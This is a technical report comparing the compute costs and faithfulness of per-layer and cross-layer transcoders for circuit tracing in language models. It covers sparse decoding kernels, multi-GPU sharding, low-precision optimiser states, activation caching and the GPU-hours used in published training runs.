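On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that adding skip connections to per-layer transcoders lowered reconstruction error but usually worsened the replacement score, except when very few features were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, but less than switching to a cross-layer transcoder.

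McDougall and colleagues viewed CLTs more favourably in their work on Gemma 3. They built attribution graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" on the 1-billion-parameter chat model and counted how many features it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer features than PLTs. Skip connections reduced the number of features needed for both kinds, and also lowered their reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues do not report matching the cost of the CLTs and PLTs.

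These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. A skip connection passes on everything in the MLP's input, including errors left over from earlier layers. If a fifth of that input comes from earlier errors, so does roughly a fifth of what the skip connection adds. All of that addition counts as explained in the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features counts in the replacement score. The number of influential features, a third measure, can fall even if more of the graph runs through errors, because the skip connection handles the linear part of the MLP without using any features.

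The models and prompts also differ. McDougall and colleagues' graph result is for one prompt, and the replication used 260. The clearly negative result comes from GPT-2, while both billion-parameter models showed some benefit. For a group training PLTs on a modern model, skip connections add little enough compute to be worth trying, as long as the group checks the replacement score as well as reconstruction error.

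### Incremental CLTs and corrected neurons

Lindsey and colleagues also tried sharing decoders. In their incremental CLT, all features that write to a layer use the same decoder matrix:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

The first feature of layer 1 therefore shares its decoder vectors with the first feature of layer 2, and so on. An incremental CLT has one encoder and one decoder per layer, so it has as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of features. The code can also keep a running total of the activations, which reduces the arithmetic to the PLT level. However, training must still process all layers together and hold their activations in memory.

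On GPT-2, incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs of similar size. With a skip connection added, they matched ordinary CLTs of similar size. This saves little money, because a group could get the same score from an ordinary CLT of similar size with fewer features. The incremental versions had 98,304 features per layer and about 1.8 billion parameters in total, which made them at most a fifth smaller than the CLTs they matched. Another variant, in which each feature uses the same decoder vector for every layer it writes to, did no better and did not reduce the arithmetic.

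Using the MLP's own neurons takes far less compute, because almost nothing has to be trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and passed the resulting MLP output through a learned linear map with as many parameters as a skip connection. The model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was much higher. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, plain pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than Google's released transcoders, but no lower than the TopK transcoders they tested. A group should therefore compare its PLTs with neurons as well as with CLTs, because mediocre PLTs may be little better than neurons.

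### Do CLTs skip steps of the computation?

One argument for CLTs is that their graphs are shorter. If a graph is shorter because the CLT left out steps that the model performs, the CLT could score higher even though its graph is a worse explanation of the model.

Researchers demonstrated the problem on a toy network whose weights they set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer. Its eight active first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output.

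A graph made with this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer in a single step. The real network can't compute the answer without the second layer's only neuron. PLTs trained on the same network kept both steps, because a first-layer PLT feature can't write to the second layer's output.

The sparsity objective encourages this kind of shortcut. TopK counts a feature once, no matter how many layers it writes to. The penalty used with JumpReLU depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes vectors of length $r$ to $n$ layers, the concatenated vector has length $r\sqrt{n}$, while $n$ separate single-layer features would have a combined length of $nr$. A feature that writes to nine layers is therefore penalized about as much as three single-layer features, and less once the tanh levels off. A CLT can do better on the sparsity objective by computing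 a later result early, if it has enough features to cover the possible inputs.

That condition is easy to meet with 16 inputs and much harder with ordinary text, so the toy network doesn't show how often shortcuts occur in language models. The same researchers found signs of them in GPT-2, where a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. PLTs trained jointly on the same data had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas PLT contributions were spread evenly across layers. But different teams trained those two dictionaries, so differences in training could explain some of this contrast.

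Another example is Gemma 2 2B's prediction of "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The PLT graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 unrelated prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT graph had no equivalent features and made the continuation look like pure memorisation. The suppression result is good evidence that the verb features matter, but, as a reader of the work objected, one missing feature could also be an ordinary gap in the CLT's dictionary.

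Another reader suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs that are neither true nor false, since a shortcut matters most if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. The researchers agreed that this would be useful, but replied that two different procedures can give the same answers on every input, as two methods of multiplication do. A shortcut that generalises is acceptable if the goal is only to predict outputs, but not if it is to find out whether a model works through intermediate steps.

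The researchers' preferred remedy was to penalise a feature's decoder vectors separately for each layer, so that a feature writing to nine layers incurs the same penalty as nine features. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, reported in the same discussion that in a small experiment this penalty barely changed how active features were spread across layers and was harder to tune.

Later results from a larger model only partly support the objection. Zhuo and colleagues let their CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base divide a fixed number of active features freely among the layers. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, got the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, whereas GPT-2's active features were concentrated in the first layer. However, layer 3 got 13.8 despite being easy to reconstruct, and layer 36 got only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features being able to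 write to later layers with little extra overhead. In Google DeepMind's CLTs, described by Lindsey and colleagues, the number of active features generally rose in later layers, then dropped sharply in the last few.

Counts of active features are indirect evidence, because a CLT with many middle-layer features could still skip a particular step. Intervening on the model is a better test. Ameisen and colleagues changed early features and compared the effects in the replacement model with those in the original. The direction of the effects matched about equally well for CLTs and PLTs. PLTs had smaller errors one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs the errors grew slightly faster over the following layers. Neither kind has a clear lead on these averages, but the averages could hide particular failures. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example. In their PLT graph for the Copenhagen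 prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, and the CLT graph does not show this.

PLTs also have faithfulness problems. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how transcoders and the original MLPs respond to small changes in their input. The transcoders matched the MLPs well mainly through features that each correspond to a single neuron, and the other features varied more between training runs. PLTs still seem the better choice for studying multi-step reasoning, since they can't skip a layer as the toy CLT did, but their circuits need the same intervention tests.

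### From small models to large ones

The largest model in Lindsey and colleagues' comparisons has 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. Zhuo and colleagues used a model eight times larger, but compared only different kinds of CLT, including "Per-Layer TopK", a CLT with the same number of active features in every layer. Results from small models may not carry over to deeper ones, because CLTs need more decoder parameters per feature as depth increases. With the same total number of parameters, PLTs for an $L$-layer model can have $(L+3)/4$ times as many features as a CLT.

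The last column below estimates how those extra features would affect the PLTs' unexplained variance. It assumes that each doubling of the dictionary lowers this variance by 11%, as it did for Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs.

| Model | Layers | PLT features per CLT feature | Reduction in unexplained variance from the extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3.8 | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 4.8 | 23% |
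| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 11 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 21 | 40% |

CLTs would keep their advantage at equal compute only if cross-layer connections became more valuable as models get deeper. They might, since a deeper model can repeat a concept over more layers, which gives a CLT more to merge. The small-model results don't show whether this benefit grows faster than the extra compute the connections require.

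Rankings of training methods may not transfer between models. JumpReLU gave the best CLTs on GPT-2. On Qwen3-8B-Base, however, it left 32% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27% for Zhuo and colleagues' method, even though it used more active features. It also had 41% dead features, compared with 3% for their method. The two teams used different sparsity penalties, so the change in ranking may not be due to model size.

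What a PLT learns also depends on model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined Google's transcoders for Gemma 3, which have the same width for every model size. In late layers, features that match single neurons made up 58% of feature activity in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Larger models have more neurons, so a dictionary of fixed width has fewer features left for anything else. A group that moves to a larger model but keeps its old dictionary width to save compute may therefore train PLTs that mostly reproduce neurons it could have studied without training a transcoder.

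## Measured savings from kernels, precision, storage and initialisation

Better training code can save compute without narrowing the dictionary, which would limit what a transcoder can learn. Several teams have measured these savings, and the largest are in arithmetic. For CLTs, the number of connected GPUs is often a tighter limit than arithmetic, and reductions in the number needed are smaller and less well tested.

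### Computing only with active features

On each token, Zhuo and colleagues' CLT activates 360 of its 1.2 million features. Dense code still multiplies every feature's decoder vectors by its activation, which is nearly always zero. Sparse decoding skips that work:

1. The encoder computes a value for every feature, because the code can't tell which ones are active until it has done so.
2. TopK or JumpReLU selects the active features, and the code records the index and value of each.
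3. The code looks up the decoder vectors at those indices, multiplies each by its value and adds them up.
4. In the backward pass, the code computes gradients only for the decoder vectors it looked up.

With $F$ features in total and $K$ of them active on each token, Zhuo and colleagues' FLOP counts per token work out to

$$C_{\text{dense}} = 4Fd + 6Fd(L+1), \qquad C_{\text{sparse}} = 4Fd + 6Kd(L+1).$$

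The term $4Fd$ is the encoder. The other term is the decoder, which runs twice because of the auxiliary loss. Sparse decoding cuts the count for their CLT from 1.09 trillion FLOPs to 20 billion, a factor of about 56. The encoder accounts for 98% of the remaining FLOPs.

These formulas also explain why McDougall and colleagues reported that sparse kernels made their effective FLOPs grow roughly linearly with the number of layers. If the number of features per layer is fixed, the encoder term grows in proportion to $L$. The sparse decoder term still grows with $L^2$, but it is so small that a model like Qwen3-8B-Base would need about 2,000 layers for the decoder term to match the encoder term. The number of parameters still grows with $L^2$, so sparse decoding saves GPU-hours without reducing the memory needed for weights and optimiser state.

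Sparse decoding saves much less time than arithmetic, because fetching vectors from GPU memory becomes the bottleneck. A dense multiplication can fetch a decoder vector once and use it for many tokens in the batch. Sparse decoding fetches it again for every token on which the feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues timed several implementations on about a million tokens, with 128 of 524,288 features active on each and decoder vectors of length 2,048:

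| Implementation | Forward pass (seconds) | Backward pass (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, COO format | 8.35 | not given |
| PyTorch embedding_bag | 1.87 | not given |
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, CSR format | 0.87 | 1.96 |
| OpenAI's kernel | 0.84 | 3.62 |
| Meta's xformers kernel | 0.84 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's and Meta's kernels reached about 95% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows in the forward pass, so better programming could make them only slightly faster. Sparse decoding needs 4,096 times fewer multiplications than dense decoding in this test, but it would be only about 14 times faster because fetching the vectors takes time. An H100 at its peak rate could do the dense forward pass in about 2.2 seconds, and it would need about 0.16 seconds just to fetch the vectors for the sparse one.

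COO and CSR are two ways of listing the active features, and choosing the wrong one made the forward pass nearly ten times slower. Lindsey and colleagues recommend CSR for most uses because it handles a varying number of active features. CSR took only 7% longer than Meta's kernel over the forward and backward passes combined, and it is included in PyTorch, which most groups already use.

Dense decoding is faster than sparse decoding when many features are active. Draye and colleagues found the crossover at about 20 active features for an expansion factor of 8, 50 for a factor of 16 and 100 for a factor of 32. If those counts are per layer, sparse decoding is faster once fewer than about 0.15% of a layer's features are active. They used embedding_bag for sparse decoding, and a faster kernel might raise the crossover. Their library monitors the number of active features (L0) and switches to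 sparse decoding when it falls below the crossover. On Llama 3.2 1B, the switch happened about a third of the way through training, so sparse decoding saved nothing before then.

JumpReLU also complicates sparse code, because the usual method for learning its thresholds sends gradients to some inactive features, which sparse code would skip. Ameisen and colleagues thought that skipping these gradients might not matter but had not tried it. TopK avoids the problem, and its fixed number of active features makes the code simpler.

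### Splitting a transcoder across cards

The simplest way to use several cards is data parallelism, in which each card holds a full copy of the network and processes different text. For Draye and colleagues' CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, every card would need the full 245 gigabytes. Splitting the features across eight cards, known as feature sharding, reduces this to about 31 gigabytes per card. Draye and colleagues found that it also increased throughput.

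However, feature sharding requires the cards to add up full-size predictions for every layer. Zhuo and colleagues reduced this traffic with a scheme that Lindsey and colleagues had described, which splits the encoder by feature and the decoder by position in the output vector. Each card holds a slice of every decoder vector and needs only the list of active features to predict the matching slice of every MLP output. For one token, the full predictions contain 147,456 numbers, while a list of 360 active features takes 1,440 numbers.

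Zhuo and colleagues timed both schemes on 128 GPUs with 8,192 tokens per step:

| Scheme | Step (seconds) | Computation and memory access | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder split by feature, dense | 1.025 | 0.800 | 0.224 |
| Decoder split by output position, dense | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.101 |
| Decoder split by output position, sparse | 0.355 | 0.281 | 0.074 |

Changing the split saved 0.47 seconds by reducing traffic between the cards and within each card's memory, without reducing the arithmetic. Skipping inactive features saved another 0.20 seconds. Together, the two changes made training 2.9 times as fast and cut the arithmetic to about 1/56 of the original. A group that estimated training time by dividing the sparse FLOP count by half its cards' peak rate would therefore get a figure that is far too low.

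At these speeds, the better code would save around 9,300 GPU-hours over one 3.2-billion-token run. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller, because Zhuo and colleagues start with ten times as many active features and reduce the number over the first quarter of training.

Communication fell by two thirds, less than expected given how few features are active. To find the 360 highest-scoring features, each card first submits 360 candidates. If all 128 cards share one CLT, they exchange about 46,000 scores per token, whereas 16 cards would exchange fewer than 6,000. Google DeepMind avoids this search by having each card select an equal share of the active features. Lindsey and colleagues note that features on different cards are then no longer ranked against each other, so a weak feature on one card can be selected over a stronger one on another.

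On a single server, changing the split brings only a modest gain. In Lindsey and colleagues' test on four A40s, which are older GPUs, splitting the decoder by output position raised utilisation from 40% to 48%. Replacing TopK with Groupmax, which is quicker to compute, raised it to 65%. So an academic group whose transcoder fits on one server can start with plain feature sharding and lose little.

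### Fewer bytes per parameter

Memory determines how many GPUs a CLT needs at once, so a small group gains most from reducing the bytes stored per parameter. Lindsey and colleagues' standard recipe uses 12 bytes per parameter, including 8 for Adam's two running averages.

One of those averages is momentum, the average of recent gradients. Lindsey and colleagues had some success training without it but were still evaluating the results. McDougall and colleagues set the momentum coefficient to zero in all their training runs, including the CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. A CLT can therefore be trained without momentum, though McDougall and colleagues don't report a comparison with ordinary Adam.

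Another option is to store the averages in 8 bits. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, describes the usual method, which divides the numbers into blocks and stores each block in 8 bits with its own scale factor. The optimiser still tracks the same quantities, but rounding can distort small gradients and rare large updates. Lindsey and colleagues found that 8-bit averages worked in some cases.

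The table shows how these changes would affect the two CLTs whose training compute Ameisen and colleagues estimated. All rows use 16-bit weights and gradients.

| Adam's averages | Bytes per parameter | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 12 | 0.80 TB | 4.8 TB | CLTs |
| 32-bit, no momentum | 8 | 0.54 TB | 3.2 TB | CLTs, without a published comparison |
| 16-bit | 8 | 0.54 TB | 3.2 TB | Single-layer SAEs |
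| 8-bit | 6 | 0.40 TB | 2.4 TB | Some CLTs; quality measured only for single-layer SAEs |
| 8-bit, no momentum | 5 | 0.34 TB | 2.0 TB | Extrapolation |

A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory. Either dropping momentum or using 8-bit averages would therefore allow the 2-million-feature CLT for Gemma 2 2B to be trained on one server, provided that the activations fit in the remaining memory. The CLT for Gemma 2 9B would still need at least 25 cards.

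The most detailed measurements come from SAEs. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each SAE had 32,768 features and trained on 500 million tokens. Neither 16-bit weights nor 8-bit matrix multiplication did measurable harm. With 8-bit averages, the SAEs explained 80.6% of the variance instead of 81.5% and did about as well on 113 classification tasks.

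But 8-bit averages led to large errors on rare inputs with unusually large activations. On Gemma's first tokens, which the SAEs had not seen in training, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of the full-precision SAE. Stochastic rounding reduced this to 2.1 times. It rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that many small updates add up correctly instead of all being rounded away. It needed no extra memory and added 1.6% to the time per step.

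Errors on the first token may matter little for circuit tracing. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens with extreme activations, which are almost always first tokens, and Lindsey and colleagues excluded an added first token from their GPT-2 graphs. But chanind-goodfire found an equally large failure on special tokens later in the text. A group studying a chat model should check the error on these tokens separately, because chat prompts contain them throughout.

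With JumpReLU, 8-bit averages caused a different problem by rounding away most updates to the thresholds. At the same sparsity setting, the SAE ended up with 70 active features per token, compared with 17 at full precision. In a shorter test with one random seed, keeping full precision for the thresholds alone largely fixed this. The failure doesn't show up in the training loss, so a group using 8-bit averages has to monitor L0 directly.

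Low precision also saves time. At 262,144 features, 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages used 45% as much memory as full precision and made each step 1.41 times as fast. chanind-goodfire then recomputed large intermediate results instead of storing them, which halved memory use again but made each step 31 to 39% slower. Together, these changes let an SAE with about a million features train on one H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B. The test ran for only 200 steps, so it doesn't show how good such a large SAE would be.

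The same number of parameters would give a CLT on Gemma 2 2B only about 5,600 features per layer. CLTs may also tolerate low precision less well than SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues' CLTs generally needed 32-bit averages with stochastic rounding, whereas the SAEs trained normally at much lower precision. Testing 8-bit averages on a small CLT would be sensible before using them in a run that occupies a whole server.

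### Caches, buffers and shuffling

Draye and colleagues found that reading activations from disk is faster than recomputing them. But writing the cache takes time, so caching saves time overall only if the group reuses the activations often enough. Several machines can each write part of the cache, which reduces the number of reuses needed.

Sparse decoding strengthens the case for caching because it makes running the language model a larger share of the total compute. It reduces the training of Zhuo and colleagues' CLT to 20 billion FLOPs per token, and running their 8-billion-parameter language model takes another 16 billion. The language model's share of GPU time is smaller than its share of FLOPs, because sparse training uses the GPUs' arithmetic units much less efficiently.

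To shrink the cache, Draye and colleagues store each activation as an 8-bit integer, with one scale factor per layer, then compress the result with zstd, a general-purpose program. This reduces storage by up to a factor of 3.6. They also offer LZ4, which is faster but compresses less. For 300 million tokens from Llama 3.2 1B, they report reducing the cache from about 20 terabytes to 4. The storage formula gives 39 terabytes before compression, which a 3.6-fold reduction would bring down to 11, so a group should allow for more than 4.

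Rounding to 8 bits introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. If the error vector is 12.5% as long as the activation vector, its squared length is only 1.6% of the activation's, which is small next to the 20 to 30% of variance that the CLTs leave unexplained. If the 12.5% is already a share of the variance, it is about half as large as the CLTs' own error and much more worrying. A group could check whether the rounding matters by training two small CLTs, one on compressed and one on uncompressed activations.

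A few extreme activations may cause much of the error, since they increase the scale used for the whole layer. chanind-goodfire measured first-token activations 14 times as large as ordinary ones in Gemma 2 2B and 55 times as large in Qwen2.5-3B. Removing such tokens before compression might reduce this error.

Researchers disagree about how much shuffling matters. Nearby tokens in a text tend to have related activations, so an unshuffled batch contains less variety. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had little effect on final performance, although training was less stable.

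Batch size could explain the difference. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that shuffling matters less in large batches. A single text of 4,096 tokens can fill a batch of that size, whereas a batch of 65,536 tokens needs 16 such texts. Neither team gives figures for the effect, so this is a guess.

A rolling buffer makes the disagreement less important. Zhuo and colleagues' buffer, when full, mixes tokens from at least 320 texts, and Ameisen and colleagues suspected that a partial shuffle would work as well as a full one. Training without a buffer saves memory, simplifies the code, and makes it easier to fine-tune the transcoder on the language model's final predictions. For ordinary training, though, a buffer of around 100 gigabytes in a server's main memory is well worth using to avoid the risk that Ameisen and colleagues found.

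### Starting from trained dictionaries

McDougall and colleagues shortened CLT training by starting from dictionaries already trained on single layers. Joining those dictionaries produced many duplicates, because the same concept appeared in several layers. To avoid this, they worked through the layers from first to last and, for each feature they chose, left out the most similar features in later layers. They began training with a high L0 target and lowered it to the final value over 50,000 steps.

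They report that this reduced training time, but not by how many hours. They support the claim with a measurement from a crosscoder, a related dictionary that reconstructs activations from several layers at once. Its decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training, which suggests that the single-layer features were a good starting point. A CLT might change more, since it has to learn how each feature affects many later MLPs.

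The saving also depends on whether the group already has PLTs. By the earlier estimates, PLTs for Gemma 2 2B take about 31 H100-hours to train and a CLT with as many features takes 220. A group that has to train the PLTs first saves compute only if initialising the CLT from them shortens its training by more than 14%. At McDougall and colleagues' batch size of 4,096, the 50,000 steps for lowering L0 use 205 million tokens, which limits how short the run can be.

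They used a similar shortcut for chat models. They fine-tuned the base model's SAEs on conversations instead of training new ones, and training converged faster. This could be especially useful to a group comparing several versions of one model.

### Smaller encoders

Once decoding is sparse, the encoder accounts for nearly all the remaining arithmetic. The research group EleutherAI tried to shrink the encoder with product keys. Two small encoders each score a short list of half-features, and every pair of half-features forms one full feature. With 256 entries in each list, 512 encoder rows can represent 65,536 features, which would otherwise need one row each. The code finds the highest-scoring entries in each list and searches only their combinations.

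EleutherAI tested this on skip transcoders for three layers of SmolLM2 135M, using 0.3 billion training tokens. A product-key transcoder could have up to four times as many features as an ordinary one and still train faster. Its features also scored slightly higher on automated interpretability tests. But because features share half-features, the encoder is less flexible, and a product-key transcoder needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. At the largest sizes, it took longer to train than ordinary transcoders with lower reconstruction error, partly because it needed smaller batches to fit in memory.

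The advantage varied between layers, and EleutherAI was unsure whether the method was worth using. CLTs might benefit more, because the encoder accounts for 98% of their arithmetic when the decoders are sparse. However, the extra features would need decoder vectors for many layers, which would take more memory.

### Engineering labour

Most of these savings need code that a group would struggle to write from scratch. Draye and colleagues' CLT-Forge provides much of this code, including feature sharding, compressed caches, sparse decoding, feature descriptions and a visual interface. It passes the trained CLT to Hanna and colleagues' library, which computes attribution graphs. Training a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with CLT-Forge took 17 hours on a single server.

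*Cross-Layer Coding* (Tigges, 2025) is another open library for training CLTs. It can save activations to disk or send them from a central server, split a CLT across GPUs and resume an interrupted run. It also supports decoder sharing, which reduces the number of decoder matrices for GPT-2 from 78 to 12.

Users of the *Cross-Layer Coding* code still have to choose the dictionary width, learning rate and sparsity. To train on several servers, they must also configure the connections and provide either a file system that all the servers can reach or an activation server fast enough to supply them with data. The *Cross-Layer Coding* script for shuffling a saved dataset writes a second copy, which temporarily doubles the storage needed.

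BatchTopK, the library's recommended method, selects the most active features across a whole batch, so after training the user must convert the result to fixed thresholds before applying it to a single prompt. Zhuo and colleagues found that such a conversion raised their CLT's unexplained variance from 27.0% to 29.0%. *Cross-Layer Coding* includes a calibration for each layer that, according to its documentation, often more than makes up for this loss. Ordinary TopK needs no conversion, which makes it a safer choice for a group with little engineering time.

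An implementation can look correct and still miss most of its potential savings. In chanind-goodfire's first attempt, all eleven precision settings ran out of memory at the same dictionary width. The code had kept a few small quantities in full precision for safety, and combining them with the largest array converted that array to full precision. Finding the problem required noticing that the expected saving was missing and knowing where to look. Fixing it cut peak memory from 42.7 to 22.5 gibibytes.

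AI coding agents have made some of this work cheaper. Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that building an interpretability tool or starting a project often took a few dollars and a good prompt. Chanin had Anthropic's Claude try to improve SAEs autonomously on a benchmark with known features. The developer Zach Goldfine built software that lets coding agents replicate interpretability papers, and used it for a draft replication across six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

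These examples make a large saving in specialist time plausible, but none of them measured it or involved training a CLT across several servers. Agents are probably most useful for the kernels and sharding code, because a program can check that the new version gives the same output as the old one and runs faster. A wrong sparsity level or poor reconstruction of rare tokens is harder to catch, since the loss can look normal. A group relying on agents would need to add tests for those failures and have access to enough connected cards to run those tests at full scale.

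## What published training runs used

Published training runs often took several times more GPU time than the dense formula predicts. The final run also often accounts for less than half of a project's total GPU time.

Few papers describe a run in enough detail to check, but three give most of the figures needed. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained PLTs on Llama 3.1 8B to detect errors in the model's step-by-step reasoning (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*). Most of that team works at Meta, and the first author is also at the University of Edinburgh. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois trained PLTs on Gemma 3 4B with images as well as text (*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*). Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a small CLT on a transformer that predicts human chess moves (*Chessformer*). The table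 compares these runs with the two CLTs from Draye and colleagues and the one from Zhuo and colleagues.

| Team | Model | Kind | Features per layer | Training data | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT | 32,768 | 3.2 billion tokens | 128 GPUs in timing tests | about 4,900* |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | PLT | 131,072 | 10 billion tokens, four passes | 32 H200s | not given |
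| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | PLT | 163,840 | about 350 million tokens* | 8 H100s | 480 |
| Draye and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 65,536 | 307 million tokens | 8 H100s | 141 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 | CLT | 24,576 | 209 million tokens | 8 H100s | 41 |
| Monroe and colleagues | MAIA-3, two of eight layers | CLT | 8 times the model's width | online games from one month | not given | not given |

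The starred figures are estimates. The first is Zhuo and colleagues' fastest step time multiplied by the number of steps, and the second is based on the sizes of the datasets.

### Predicted and actual GPU-hours

The CLT on Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours and 35 minutes to train on eight H100s, or 141 H100-hours. It has 20.4 billion parameters, so the dense formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 21 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. The run used 6.7 times as many, so it did useful arithmetic at about 7% of the cards' peak rate. The true rate was probably lower, because the code can skip inactive features after the first third of training.

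The cache held about 300 million tokens and the run processed 307 million, so it used nearly every token only once. Repeated passes over the data therefore can't explain the gap.

Supplying the GPUs with activations is a more likely cause. Each step used 8,192 tokens, which makes it possible to compare the time per step with the time the arithmetic should have taken:

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
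| Time per step | 0.71 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Arithmetic at 50% utilisation | 0.31 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Remaining time | 0.40 seconds | 1.44 seconds |
| Activations per step, at 2 bytes per value | 0.30 GB | 1.07 GB |

The smaller model needs more time for arithmetic because Draye and colleagues trained its CLT in 32-bit precision, for which an H100's ordinary peak rate is about 15 times lower. In both runs, the time not spent on arithmetic is about 1.3 seconds per gigabyte of activations, as would be expected if preparing the activations limited training speed. The disks were probably fast enough, since reading a compressed 4-terabyte cache over 17.6 hours requires only about 63 megabytes per second. Decompressing the data and copying it to eight cards seem more likely to have been the slow steps.

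This evidence is weak because it rests on two runs and an assumed utilisation, and the match disappears if the GPT-2 run used the H100's faster 32-bit mode. A group could test the explanation on its own server by timing a few hundred steps on random numbers already in GPU memory. If these steps are much faster than normal training steps, the group should fix its data loading before renting more GPUs.

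Training can reach 50% utilisation when the data arrive fast enough. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large collection of SAEs that Google trained on Gemma 2, and reports 50.8% utilisation for one with about 131,000 features. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte of activations per second. Google built dedicated servers that kept batches in memory and supplied several training jobs at once. The CLT on Llama 3.2 1B used about 0.6 gigabytes per second and would have needed about 4.3 to reach 50% utilisation.

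Other runs show gaps too, but their causes are harder to identify. Yang and colleagues used eight H100s for about 60 hours, or 480 H100-hours. If each step used 12 examples in total, their 30,000 steps covered the dataset of 360,000 examples exactly once. Training the PLTs and running the language model should then have taken about 35 H100-hours, so the run used about 14 times the estimate. If each of the eight cards processed 12 examples per step, the run made eight passes over the data and used about 1.7 times the estimate.

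For Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, the dense formula gives about 1,000 H100-hours, but their timings imply 4,900 GPU-hours. If their GPUs were comparable to H100s, the run took about five times the estimate, even though a large company's team had carefully optimised the code. Sparse decoding and the extra loss for dead features make this comparison imprecise. Even so, an academic group budgeting for a CLT would be wise to assume 5 to 10% of peak throughput until it has timed its own code.

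### Industrial runs

The first Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the training compute of GPT-3. GPT-3's training is usually estimated at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, so Gemma Scope would need at least 35,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or about $120,000 at the rental price used above. Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. They stored each value in 32 bits, so 8 billion tokens from one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes.

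Storing that much data still cost them less than recomputing it. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them one more time. A university group may not save as much, because the saving depends on what it pays for disks and whether it can read them quickly enough.

Much of the total compute went toward giving users a choice of SAEs. The main release covers more than 400 combinations of model, layer, location and width, and Lieberum and colleagues trained each combination at several levels of sparsity, producing more than 2,000 SAEs. Only one set, for Gemma 2 2B, consisted of transcoders, so the total is a poor guide to the compute needed for circuit tracing alone.

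Transcoders have a much larger part in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues trained eight for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, one for each combination of two widths, two sparsity targets, and the presence or absence of a skip connection. The models have 188 layers in total, which makes about 1,500 transcoders, each with a second version fine-tuned for the chat model. The team mostly kept the earlier training recipe, which used 4 billion tokens for the narrowest dictionaries and 8 billion for most others.

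The release includes CLTs for only the two smallest models, each with about 262,000 or 524,000 features. These counts are probably totals over all layers, because the team built each CLT from a selection of single-layer features. If so, the largest CLT for the 1-billion-parameter model has about 9 billion parameters. A CLT for the 27-billion-parameter model with the same expansion factor would have about a trillion.

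Google had to divide its effort among five models, and it judged PLTs worth training for all five but CLTs for only the smallest two. It could presumably have trained larger CLTs than it did, since Zhuo and colleagues trained one with 94 billion parameters. This choice is therefore better evidence about whether larger CLTs are worth the money than about whether they can be trained.

Zhao and colleagues used 32 H200s to train PLTs with 34 billion parameters in total. Four passes over 10 billion tokens would take about 4,600 H200-hours at 50% utilisation, or six days on all 32 cards. At the speeds of the academic runs, the same training would take several weeks.

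The full training run may have been longer than necessary. The training loss generally levelled off after about 4,000 steps. Each step covered 4,096 items, probably passages of text, since each GPU handled only 32 at a time. If the passages were about 1,000 tokens long, the full run had around 10,000 steps, and the loss levelled off about 40% of the way through. Stopping then could save more than half the GPU time, but features can keep changing after the loss levels off, so the features from a shorter run would need checking.

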